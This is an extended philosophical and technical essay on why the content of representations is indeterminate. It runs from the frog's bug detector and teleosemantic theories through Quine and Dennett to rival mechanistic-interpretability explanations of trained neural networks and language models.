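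"What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain" describes four main groups of fibres in the frog's optic nerve. One responds to sharp edges, moving or still, another only to moving edges, and a third to dimming. The fourth group, called convexity detectors, responds to dark objects with a curved or pointed boundary. One such fibre might cover about 7° of the visual field. It did not respond to a dark square 8° wide that entered edge first, but responded well when the square entered corner first. It responded best to objects about half as wide as the area it covered, especially if they moved in jerks. If the object stopped inside that area, the fibre kept firing until the researchers turned off the lights for a moment.

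In another test, they waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's point of view, in front of the eye. The fibre did not respond. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together.

Lettvin and colleagues compared the eye to a man who watches the clouds and reports to a weather station in code. Someone who can see the same part of the sky can easily work out his code, but not by flashing lights at him. This is a good argument for testing a frog with natural objects, but it makes working out what the frog's signals represent look too easy. As with the red, ripe apples, if dark clouds always bring rain, seeing the same sky won't show whether he is reporting the clouds or the rain, and someone would have to ask him.

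Later recordings showed that no type of cell in the retina responds only to prey, so the brain has to combine signals from several types. Philosophers usually simplify the case by supposing that a small dark thing moving past the eye produces a single state, R, in the frog's brain, and that R triggers a snap of the tongue.

### Four contents for one snap

A fly will produce R, and so will a pellet from an air gun. At least four contents fit these facts, and they differ over which snaps are mistakes:

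| If R represents | Snapping at a fly is | Snapping at an edible beetle is | Snapping at a pellet is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | Correct | A mistake | A mistake |
| Food | Correct | Correct | A mistake |
| A small, dark, moving thing | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A fly or a pellet | Correct | A mistake | Correct |

The recordings and the snaps are the same whichever row is right, so philosophers have looked for something else that could decide between them.

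The simplest theory is that a state represents whatever causes it. Since flies, beetles and pellets all cause R, it would represent any of them. This can't be right, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains, because anything new that fooled the frog would become part of what R represents, so the frog could never be wrong.

Jerry Fodor tried to repair the causal theory by asking which causes depend on which others. Flies cause R only because small dark things do. If small dark things stopped causing R, flies would stop too, but if the frog became blind to flies alone, other small dark things would still cause R. This one-way dependence favours "small dark thing" as the content. But small dark things depend in the same way on the image they cast on the retina. Without a suitable image they wouldn't cause R, but the same image from a projector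 would. The same argument therefore seems to favour the retinal image as the content. Fodor's theory also applies only to an "intact" perceiver, and it is hard to say what that means without some idea of how a perceiver is supposed to work.

### Selection in place of a designer

Most of the rival theories get this idea from natural selection. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts today because ancestral hearts pumped. If a trait's function is what it was selected for, the heart's function is to pump, and a heart too diseased to pump is failing at its function. Learning can also give a behavior a function, when an animal keeps doing it because of its results. On these theories, an animal's history determines what counts as a fault in the animal, as the 6502's designers did for their chip, but without anyone having intended it.

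Fred Dretske defined representation in terms of information and function. A state R of the frog's bug detector indicates a fly if, under suitable conditions, the probability that there is a fly given R is 1. R represents a fly if its function is to indicate flies. Once R has that function, the frog is mistaken whenever R occurs without a fly. But Fodor doubted that anything in nature was ever reliable enough to acquire such a function. If drifting seeds sometimes set off R in ancestral frogs, R indicated at most small dark moving things, so selection can't have favoured it for indicating flies.

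Dretske worried about a different case. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them down towards oxygen-free mud, where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their deaths. This looks like a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free mud, but not if it is to indicate the local magnetic field. Ancestral bacteria found the mud by following the field, so selection favoured magnets that indicated both.

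Dretske suggested that learning might solve this problem. If an animal can keep learning new signs of the same distant thing, it can't be representing a fixed list of nearby signs. Barry Loewer pointed out that learning ends at death, so the list is finite. The proposal also seems to exclude innate abilities. Ewert reports in *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* that young toads can pick out prey-like objects when they start to live on land, before they have ever caught anything. Dretske later dropped learning as a requirement for having content.

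Fodor had a more general objection to using selection to decide what the detector represents. If every small dark moving thing in the ancestral pond was a fly, the frogs that snapped at flies were the same frogs that snapped at specks, so selection could not have favored one over the other. The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. Hearts always thumped when they pumped, but only the pumping helped keep animals alive, so hearts were selected for pumping.

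This reply is right about hearts but doesn't settle the case of the frog, because the prey's being a speck and its being food both helped the frog. Neander gives the example of a gene that alters an antelope's haemoglobin so that it takes up more oxygen. This lets the antelope move to higher ground, where it finds better pasture and so survives to breed. Selection favoured the gene for all of these effects, and nothing in the history makes one of them the function. *Living with semantic indeterminacy* (Bergman, 2024) describes a similar sequence for an idealised frog. A dark speck crosses the frog's view and casts an image on its retina. R occurs, and the frog's tongue catches the speck, which is an insect and nourishes the frog. Knowing every step doesn't tell us whether R represents a speck or an insect.

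Sometimes even knowing what caused the detector to evolve doesn't settle which of two things it represents. Suppose every fly that ancestral frogs met contained both protein and fat, and the frogs needed both. If a new kind of fly had protein but no fat, detecting it would be a success if the detector represents protein and a failure if it represents fat. A designer could have decided in advance whether to count such a fly, but the frog's detector had no designer.

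### What feeds the animal and what sets it off

Ruth Millikan looks at the consumer of R, here the system that catches prey. Ancestral snaps helped that system survive only when there was food where the tongue landed, so on her theory R represents frog food, and a response to a pellet is an error. R can represent food even if it is unreliable. Similarly, a beaver's tail splash, which sends other beavers diving for cover, can mean danger even if most splashes are false alarms.

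But snapping at food didn't always help ancestral frogs. An infected fly could make a frog ill, and a nearby crow could eat the frog. If R represents whatever had to be true for a snap to help, it seems to represent something absurdly specific, such as uninfected food with no crow nearby.

Paul Pietroski invented creatures called the kimu to press a related objection. They were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state, B, in response to red. These kimu enjoy being in B, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and selection favours the mutation for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, B represents the absence of snorf, even in a kimu that has never met one and wouldn't recognise one. Yet the kimu would eagerly approach a red flag planted in a crowd of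 snorf.

Millikan accepts that B means roughly "fewer snorf this way". She argues that animals must be able to represent properties that can't directly affect their senses. Otherwise, she says, a tortoise could never represent its food as food. The flag example would not refute her, since she already agrees that red causes B. Her verdict still seems hard to believe, because it implies that the kimu have information about an animal they know nothing about.

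Karen Neander looks instead at the system that produces R. The frog's visual system can't detect nutrients, so it can't have been selected for responding to them. It was selected for responding to certain visible features, so R represents something small, dark and moving. The image on the retina also causes R, but Neander doesn't count it as what R represents, because the system responds to the image as a means of responding to the object. She thinks scientists need this kind of content to explain how an animal sees.

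Ewert's experiments on toads show what such an explanation looks like. He moved cardboard shapes around a toad and counted how often it turned towards them. The toad treats a stripe as prey when it moves lengthwise, like a worm, but not when it moves broadside on. The response depends on the stripe's orientation relative to its direction of motion, so a horizontal stripe attracts the toad when it moves sideways but not when it moves up and down.

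The toad's T5.2 neurons share this preference, but the cells in its retina don't. T5.2 neurons are in the tectum, a part of the midbrain that receives signals from the eyes. Ewert recorded from them while toads moved about freely. When a worm-like stripe appeared to one side, a neuron's firing rose steeply, and the toad turned towards the stripe just after the peak. When the same stripe moved broadside on, the neuron fired only once or twice and the toad stayed still. After Ewert destroyed a neighbouring region that normally inhibits these neurons, both they and the toad stopped distinguishing between the two kinds of movement. Electrically stimulating the layer that contains the neurons makes a toad try to catch prey that isn't there.

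This is good evidence that the toad uses the neurons to catch prey, and it fits both theories. On Millikan's theory, a healthy toad that snaps at a cardboard worm is mistaken, while on Neander's it is correct, and the mistakes are made by animals with brain damage, which may try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own legs. Ewert calls T5.2 neurons prey detectors, but he defines prey as whatever toads try to catch, so the cardboard counts as prey.

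One of Ewert's findings makes the disagreement clear. When a black stripe moves like a worm across a white background, toads snap at the front end, where a real worm's head would be. When a white stripe moves across a black background, they snap at the back end and usually miss. A black stripe darkens the background at its front edge, while a white one leaves darkness behind it, so the toad aims at the place that has just darkened in both cases. With the white stripe, it locates the darkening correctly but misses the head. Ewert remarks that this can be seen as a failure to catch prey or as the same visual response in both cases.

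Neander's theory explains the miss very well, but it has trouble accounting for the response's purpose. Toads evolved to snap at small moving things because doing so got them food. Yet if a healthy toad filled its stomach with cardboard, Neander would have to say that its visual system had made no mistake.

### Food at a place

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea allows different relations to fix content in different systems. He first identifies the outcomes that a system produces reliably in varied conditions and that selection, learning or the organism's own survival has helped to maintain. He then asks what relation between the system's internal states and the world explains how the system achieves those outcomes. Sometimes the relation is a correlation. In other cases it is a structural correspondence, where relations among the internal states match relations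 among the things they represent, as on a map, and the system uses that match.

The frog's brain has both. R correlates with food, and the tectum contains a map of the retina. Lettvin and colleagues found that the fibres are thoroughly scrambled in the optic nerve but end in order in the tectum. About three months after they cut the nerve, the fibres had grown back to the correct regions. In the 1940s Roger Sperry had cut the nerve and also turned the eye upside down. After the nerve grew back, his frogs struck downwards at prey above them, and they did not learn to correct this.

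Function therefore clearly settles which place is represented. Sperry's frogs were wrong about where their prey was, whether we call it a speck or an insect. The map doesn't indicate what is at that place. On Shea's account, the signal probably represents food, since food explains how snapping keeps frogs alive. But if the outcome to explain is that the tongue hits its target, a speck in the right position is enough. Shea would have to say why one of these outcomes matters more than the other, and Millikan and Neander disagree over much the same choice.

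### What another experiment could settle

Some candidates really can be tested. A 2-centimetre square at 10 centimetres casts an image of the same size as a 4-centimetre square at 20 centimetres. Ewert varied the size and distance of squares for freely moving toads and found that the retinal cells responded to the size of the image, whereas tectal neurons responded to the actual size of the object. This counts against the idea that the tectal neurons represent only the size of the image. (Earlier tests on immobilised toads had missed the difference.)

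Toads can also stop responding to a prey-like object they see repeatedly. In Wang and Ewert's *Configurational pattern discrimination in toads*, toads that had got used to one worm-like dummy responded again to some new patterns but not to others. The toads could therefore distinguish some patterns that had at first attracted them about equally. Wang and Ewert suggest that this may save a toad from chasing leaves in the wind.

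An experimenter could take this further by showing two groups of toads the same dummy equally often and feeding only one group for snapping at it. If only the unfed toads lost interest, their brains would be using the absence of food to correct their behaviour. That would give Millikan some support, because going unfed would count as a failure for the toads themselves as well as for an outside observer. But Neander could reply that the toads still see a small moving thing and have learned that it isn't worth catching. Further recordings might show whether the visual response had changed or only the decision to snap, but not what the visual response represented before the training.

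### Whether there is an answer to find

Bergman reports that no proposal for choosing between the speck and the insect has won broad agreement. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, agrees that the existing accounts fail, but proposes a new version based on explanation. Bergman suggests accepting that R has several contents. On this view, when a pellet flies past, R is correct as a representation of a speck and incorrect as a representation of an insect, and there is no further question about whether it is correct overall.

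R still can't represent the absence of an insect, and the contents it does have complement one another. People usually think of truth as all or nothing, so Bergman has to allow that a representation can be correct in some respects without being simply true. That seems acceptable for a frog, since someone who knows about both the speck and the insect can already explain why the frog snaps and why snapping usually helps.

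W. V. Quine reached a broader conclusion about human language. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist who hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "attached part of a rabbit", because the two are always present together. The linguist might point to an ear and then a foot and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. But the phrase she translates as "the same as" could also mean "part of the same animal as", and then the answer "yes" would fit both translations of "gavagai". Quine argued that rival translations could fit everything people were disposed to say, and that no further fact would make one of them correct.

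Even the tablet from Pylos would not have changed Quine's mind, because someone could still read the word for "tripods" as "attached tripod parts" by taking the numeral 2 to count the tripods those parts belonged to. John Searle objected that he knows from his own case that he means rabbits and not parts of rabbits. This is hard to deny, but nobody can know from their own case what a frog represents.

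Frances Egan doubts that biology will supply what Searle takes for granted. In a comment on the online discussion *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, she says that neither informational nor teleological theories pick out contents as precise as those people assume mental representations have. On her view, a scientific theory of vision describes what the brain computes, and talk of flies or food is a "gloss" that helps people connect the theory to the animal's life. Researchers who study the retina can say "small dark thing" and those who study feeding can say "food" without having to refute each other.

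Richmond holds a related view in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* He imagines someone who finds a computer on a beach and wants to know how it works. She might treat some of its voltages as 1s and 0s and some of its circuits as logic gates. She can then use logic to model the wiring, and test that model, without deciding whether the voltages really represent anything. He thinks neuroscientists do the same with brains. For example, the activity of cells in a mouse's hippocampus correlates with both where the animal is and which way it intends to turn. The second correlation arises only because mice tend to move to one side before turning, so location gives the better model.

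Experiments could settle that dispute because the two models made different predictions about the cells. "Speck" and "food" need not lead to different predictions about R, so on Richmond's view there may be nothing left to argue about. He says that what counts as a misrepresentation depends on what researchers want their model to explain. A frog full of pellets has failed to feed whether or not anyone is modelling it, but we can say so without also saying that R was false. The view is harder to extend to people. A gloss is useful because the scientists who offer it mean something by it, and the fact that they mean something can't itself be just a gloss that someone else has put on their brains.

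### Quarters and balboas

Daniel Dennett argued in "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987) that a designer's intentions don't by themselves settle what her machine represents. If he is right, the frog's problem is not simply that it has no designer. His example is the "two-bitser", a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. When someone inserts a quarter, the machine goes into a state Q and delivers a drink. It also goes into Q, mistakenly, when someone inserts a worthless metal slug of the right size and weight.

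Dennett then supposes that someone moves the machine to Panama, where it accepts quarter-balboas, which are the same size and weight as American quarters. Once its new owner uses it to sell drinks for balboas, Q stands for a quarter-balboa, and accepting an American quarter is the mistake, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. He also imagines zookeepers who save a dying species of frog by launching food pellets past them. After several generations, none of the frogs has ever seen a fly. If R used to represent flies, it must have come to represent pellets at some point, but there was no particular day when this happened.

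He is right that a specification isn't enough. Suppose a 6502 program stores temperatures that its programmer documented as Celsius. If a later owner connects a Fahrenheit sensor and reads the display in Fahrenheit, the byte for 65 now stands for 65 degrees Fahrenheit. Designers also leave cases undecided. The makers of the drinks machine may never have considered whether it should accept a quarter withdrawn from circulation, and if the owner has no opinion either, Q is as indeterminate as R.

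Still, designers and users can settle in advance what would count as a mistake, and natural selection can't, because it acts only on differences that have affected survival. The machine can no more detect a perfect slug than the frog can detect nutrients, so we could say, as Neander does of the frog, that Q represents only a disc of a certain size and weight. Nobody says this about the machine, because its owner wants money, and she can declare that accepting a perfect slug would be a mistake even if nobody has made such a slug yet.

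Dennett would reply that the owner's thoughts also got their content from evolution and learning, so they could be indeterminate too. If he is right, her word can't make Q more determinate than her own thoughts are. But those thoughts probably leave far fewer possibilities open than R does. She can weigh a coin, examine it under a microscope or ask the mint, whereas the frog's evidence is little more than the sight of a small dark thing moving past.

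## Trained neural networks, where everything can be measured

An artificial neural network is partly designed, like the drinks machine, and partly not, like the frog. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results, and often applies a function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. People choose how many units there are and how they connect, and they write the training rule, but nobody decides what a unit in the middle of the network should stand for. The training rule starts from random weights and adjusts them over many examples until the outputs improve.

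The training rule defines what counts as a mistake in a network's output. If people train a network to add, an answer of 5 for 2 + 2 is wrong. But the rule doesn't determine what would count as a mistake in the units that led to the 5, or even which groups of units matter.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to translate a network's inner workings into algorithms that people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that these researchers know every weight exactly, can repeat any run perfectly, and can set any internal number to any value. Jonas and Kording had similar access to their simulated 6502, and they also knew how the chip worked. Researchers who study a trained network have no such answers to check against, but they can't attribute disagreements about what its states represent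 to poor measurement.

### Copying a state from one run to another

Suppose someone trains a network to add three numbers, x, y and z. She suspects that it first adds x and y and stores the sum in a group of units, h. She may be able to decode x + y from h, but that wouldn't show that the network uses the sum. An interchange intervention tests whether it does by copying h from one run into another.

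Say the network gives 6 for the input 1, 2, 3 and 17 for the input 4, 5, 8. She runs it on 1, 2, 3 again, but replaces h with the value it had for 4, 5, 8. The result she should expect depends on what h holds:

| If h holds | The copied value is | The rest of the network supplies | The output should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 9 | z = 3 | 12 |
| y + z | 13 | x = 1 | 14 |
| y | 5 | x + z = 4 | 9 |
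| Nothing the network uses | Irrelevant | x + y + z = 6 | 6 |

One pair of inputs isn't enough. If the second input had been 4, 5, 6, the first two hypotheses would both have predicted 12. Researchers therefore try many pairs and calculate the interchange accuracy:

accuracy = share of pairs (b, s) for which N(b, with h from s) = A(b, with v from s)

Here N is the network, A is the proposed algorithm, and v is the algorithm's variable, such as x + y. b is the input being run, and s is the input that supplies the copied value. An accuracy of 1 means the algorithm correctly predicts the result of every swap.

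### Tens of thousands of explanations for one tiny network

A perfect score is stronger evidence that someone has found a network's algorithm if no other explanation can get one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether only one explanation could. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They chose a network this small so they could search it exhaustively.

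The researchers first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that connect the inputs to the output. They found 85 perfect circuits, which still computed XOR after everything else was removed. They then tried to label the units in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, in ways consistent with the units' activity. Each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

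They also searched in the opposite direction, by starting with an algorithm and looking for places in the network where it achieved perfect interchange accuracy. There are 56 ways to build XOR from AND, OR and negation in up to three levels, but they tried only two algorithms on this network. Both fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 places. (These were "minimal" mappings, a count that leaves out any mapping a broader perfect one already includes.)

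An invented network with four hidden units shows how two circuits can both be perfect. For inputs a and b, let

p = ReLU(a − b), q = ReLU(b − a), h = ReLU(a + b), k = ReLU(a + b − 1)

The output is p + q + h − 2k, and anything above ½ counts as 1.

| a, b | p | q | h | k | Full output | p + q alone | h − 2k alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
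| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The units p and q compute "a but not b, or b but not a". The units h and k compute "at least one, but not both". Someone who found either pair would have a perfect circuit and could miss the other pair. An interchange intervention would reveal the problem here. If she runs the network on 1, 0 but takes the value of p from the run on 0, 0, an explanation based on p and q alone predicts an output of 0, but the output stays at 1 because h is still active. In the network that Méloux and colleagues trained, however, many rival explanations passed the interchange test as well.

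A unit's activity can also be interpreted in more than one way. The values of h are 0, 1, 1 and 2. If everything above 0 counts as "on", h is an OR gate, and if only 2 counts, it is an AND gate. Other units may rule out one of these interpretations, as they do here, but the number of consistent combinations of interpretations can grow very quickly with the size of the network.

Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on many networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect minimal mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. Fewer than 2 per cent of the trained networks had exactly one perfect minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

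These totals somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because two explanations count separately even if they only place the same algorithm in slightly different parts of the network. There is also very little to explain in XOR, which has only four possible inputs and a one-bit answer to each. When the researchers trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell significantly up to four gates and showed no clear change beyond that. Additional behaviour can rule out explanations that fit a single gate, much as a longer message rules out possible keys to a cipher.

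They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. But those layers had only three units each, so the result is weak evidence about networks that are large throughout. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the options to one either. Allowing more complicated mappings doesn't solve the problem, because a theorem shows that with no limit on complexity, practically any algorithm can be aligned with any network.

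### Two accounts of how a network shuffles cards

Méloux and colleagues deliberately looked for rival explanations in their work on XOR. Rival explanations also arose in research on networks that combine permutations, where two teams each reached a different one and believed it. A permutation is a rearrangement. Five cards, for example, can be rearranged in 120 ways. The network receives two permutations, a and b, and must output the single permutation ab that has the same effect as doing both. Mathematicians call the 120 permutations, together with this way of combining them, a group.

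Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that such networks turn permutations into matrices and multiply them. Adding hours on a clock shows the idea. If each hour is a turn of 30°, then 9 o'clock is 270° and five more hours are 150°. The total is 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock. A two-by-two matrix can describe a turn, and multiplying two such matrices gives the effect of both turns. Larger matrices do the same for shuffles. (Mathematicians call such a set of matrices a "representation" of the group, in a sense that doesn't involve being right or wrong about anything.)

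If ρ(a) is the matrix for a, then ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The network would then score every possible answer c by

score(c) = trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹)

where c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes c, and the trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when c⁻¹ exactly undoes the two shuffles, so that c is the right answer. Chughtai and colleagues reported finding ρ(a) and ρ(b) in the network's first layer and ρ(ab) in the middle.

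Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same problem and concluded that it wasn't multiplying matrices, apart from a trivial one-number case. On their account, most units help answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the two shuffles together move the top card to the bottom. The answer is yes if the first shuffle moves the top card to some place in the pack and the second moves whatever is in that place to the bottom.

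Suppose the five places are numbered 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The unit takes the number of the place where the first shuffle puts the top card and subtracts the number of the place from which the second shuffle moves a card to the bottom. If the places match, the difference is 0 and the answer is yes. If the first shuffle moves the top card to the second place and the second shuffle moves the fourth card to the bottom, the difference is 2 − (−2) = 4 and the answer is no. If those two places are swapped, the answer is still no, but the difference is −4, which ReLU turns into 0, the output for yes. The network therefore needs another unit with the signs reversed. There are 25 questions of this type, one for each card and place, and their answers together identify the permutation. The set of permutations for which the answer to one of these questions is yes, such as all those that move the top card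 to the bottom, is called a coset.

The two teams could disagree because most of the evidence fitted both accounts. Stander and colleagues prove that counting the cosets that ab and c share gives scores that correlate with the matrix scores. Units that respond to cosets also produce the mathematical patterns that Chughtai and colleagues had taken as signs of matrices.

Interventions gave much better evidence. If the coset account is right, all that matters is whether a unit's total is zero, and ReLU obscures this by turning negative totals into zero. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which turns −4 into 4, should therefore improve the network. Stander and colleagues did this in 128 trained networks. Accuracy was 100 per cent, and the loss, a finer measure of error, fell. Changing a component after training usually makes a network worse, and the matrix account gave no reason to expect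 an improvement. They also reversed the sign of one permutation's contribution, and accuracy fell to zero. When they reversed both, it stayed at 100 per cent, as the coset account predicts.

This is strong evidence against the claim that these networks literally multiply matrices, but it does not show that the coset account is complete. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) argues that both teams missed much of the internal structure, and it proposes a new account that combines theirs. The researchers tested it with compact proofs, which use an explanation to guarantee a minimum accuracy with less work than checking every input. An explanation that leaves out something important will give a poor guarantee or none. The proofs supported the new account for a large fraction of the networks. Many of the networks for which the proofs failed turned out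 not to work as the account described.

*Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) still builds on the matrix algorithm to explain transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and extends it to operations that don't form a group.

Stander and colleagues thought of cosets when they plotted one unit's activity before ReLU and saw that it took only a few distinct values. They could then test every unit against all 156 subgroups of the five-card group, because mathematicians had already listed them. This would be hard to repeat with a language model, because nobody has a comparable list of the structures it might contain.

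### Black and white, or mine and yours

A network's internal code can look complicated because investigators describe its content in the wrong terms. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. They never gave it the rules or a picture of the board. They then tried to decode from its activity whether each square was empty, black or white. Non-linear decoders did well but linear ones did poorly, which suggested a complicated code.

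In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg described the discs differently. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, and linear decoders then worked very well. To see why this matters, let m be +1 for mine and −1 for yours, and let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. If +1 stands for black and −1 for white, then

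colour = m × t

This is XOR in another notation, so no weighted sum of m and t can compute it. A linear decoder for colour would therefore fail even if the activity carried m and t in the simplest possible way.

Li and colleagues had already shown that changing the board encoded in the activity changed the predicted moves. The new description gave Nanda and colleagues a simpler way to make such changes: they could change a disc's owner by pushing the activity in a single direction.

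### The unspoken spider

Large language models are much harder to study than any of these networks. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) claims that models made by the researchers' company, Anthropic, use internal states that stand for concepts the models haven't put into words. The paper also compares these states with a theory of human consciousness, but the evidence about what the states do doesn't depend on that comparison.

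One of their prompts is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues with 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the researchers found it in the middle layers with a method called the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, they calculated how a small change in the activity h_ℓ affects the activity in the final layer, now or later in the text, averaged over a thousand prompts:

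J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

This gives a direction for every token in the model's vocabulary. More activity in the "spider" direction makes the model, on average, more likely to produce the word "spider" at some point.

Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the amounts of activity in the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unspoken middle step, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept 70 per cent of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

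The "spider" direction might have contained a little of "8", in which case the swap would have changed the answer directly. To check, the researchers compared swapping the middle concepts with swapping the answers. Swaps of the middle concepts took effect earlier, by about 17 per cent of the network's depth, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has worked out the answer.

To compare these directions with other activity related to the same concepts, the researchers also estimated each concept's pattern of activity without the lens, then split it into a part the lens directions could express and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the pattern's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61 per cent of 90 prompts. Swapping the much larger remainder did so on 28 per cent, and on only 6 per cent when they held the lens part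 at its normal value. So a decoder could learn a good deal about the concept from activity that has little effect on the answer.

Another experiment shows that a model can use a state for one task and not for another. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, the lens detected "Spanish" at similar rates across tasks. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" made the model say that the passage was in French, and name Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in the same language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The direction represented the passage's language for some consumers, but whatever continued the text seems to have got the language from somewhere else.

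Neel Nanda, who now leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, examined these claims in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. He repeated the main results on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights are public. He is convinced that models store intermediate concepts, but less sure that the lens finds exactly the states they use. It can miss concepts that don't correspond to a single token, and he expects it to show some that aren't there. He doesn't consider the lens canonical and thinks other methods could find the same concepts.

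Nanda's commentary also raises another explanation for some of the swaps. If the prompt asks for the capital of the country that makes champagne, the model might never work out "France" as a separate step. It could get Paris by combining a general "Frenchness" with the idea of a capital city, and a swap from "France" to "China" would work because it replaced the Frenchness. Nanda considers this unlikely because, in Anthropic's tests, swapping the country worked better than swapping the capital in the layers where the country should matter. But on some of his own prompts in Qwen, the two swaps worked about equally well, as this explanation would lead us to expect.

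The forum post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports worse results on two versions of GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. A simpler method, the logit lens, beat the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in the small version and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. This is a good reason not to assume that the J-lens works on every model, but it doesn't undermine the swaps in Claude. Those swaps are good evidence that something in Claude represents a spider and affects the answer, but weaker evidence that the "spider" direction is exactly what carries that representation.

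### Whether one explanation is enough

It may not matter that several explanations fit, as long as each one lets people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues, who take this pragmatic view seriously, describe a dispute over one method. Critics warned that an intervention might work by activating a pathway the network doesn't normally use. Defenders answered, among other things, that the method's explanations were still useful for predicting and changing what the network did. That answer is good enough for many engineering purposes.

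Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that a network contains an explanation of what it does, and that a faithful account must match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. But the explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted had already passed tests of intermediate steps, so getting a unique answer requires a stricter test.

The pragmatic reply also depends on which predictions people need. The matrix and coset accounts both give the right product for every pair of shuffles, but only the coset account predicted what would happen when Stander and colleagues replaced ReLU. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives a more practical example. Suppose researchers find a change in a language model's activity that makes it refuse harmful requests. Their tests show that the change works on the prompts they tried, but not that it will work on a new prompt designed to get round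 the refusal.

Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to say which explanations their evidence can't tell apart, and to claim only what those explanations have in common. They compare such explanations to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. In the invented XOR network, an engineer who knows only about p and q can predict every output correctly. But if she removes those two units to stop the network computing XOR, it will still compute it using h and k.

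## When a mapping can always be found, and what makes it unique

The rival explanations of small trained networks at least had to pass a test. Some philosophers have argued that the problem is much more serious, because anyone free to choose the mapping can interpret almost any object as computing almost anything. If so, we learn nothing about a brain by finding a mapping that fits it.

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary open system realises every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule that gives the next state from the present one and any input. An open system is one that outside influences can reach, such as a rock. In 1990 John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements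 of its molecules had the same structure as the program.

### A rock that runs a traffic light

A simple traffic light has three states and goes from red to green to amber and back to red. Suppose someone measures a rock's temperature every minute as the morning sun warms it.

| Minute | Temperature (°C) | One mapping | Another mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0 | Red | Red |
| 2 | 14.2 | Green | Amber |
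| 3 | 14.5 | Amber | Green |
| 4 | 14.9 | Red | Red |
| 5 | 15.1 | Green | Amber |
| 6 | 15.2 | Amber | Green |

If "red" means 14.0 or 14.9 degrees, "green" means 14.2 or 15.1, and "amber" means 14.5 or 15.2, the rock goes through the states of a traffic light in the right order. With the labels in the last column, the same rock goes through them in reverse order.

Putnam used the object's complete physical state instead of its temperature. He assumed that outside influences keep an open system from ever being in exactly the same state twice. Each moment then has its own state, which can be given any label, so matching a longer program only requires a longer list of labels.

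The rock contributes only a supply of different states. We wrote the table after taking the temperatures, and we can't use it to predict minute 7, when we would have to add another entry. *The Multiple-Computations Theorem* describes the resulting difficulty as the problem of singling out one computation. The problem is harder because, according to *What is a physical realization* (Giunti, 2017), neither philosophers nor cognitive scientists have a precise, shared definition of what it takes for a physical system to realise an abstract one.

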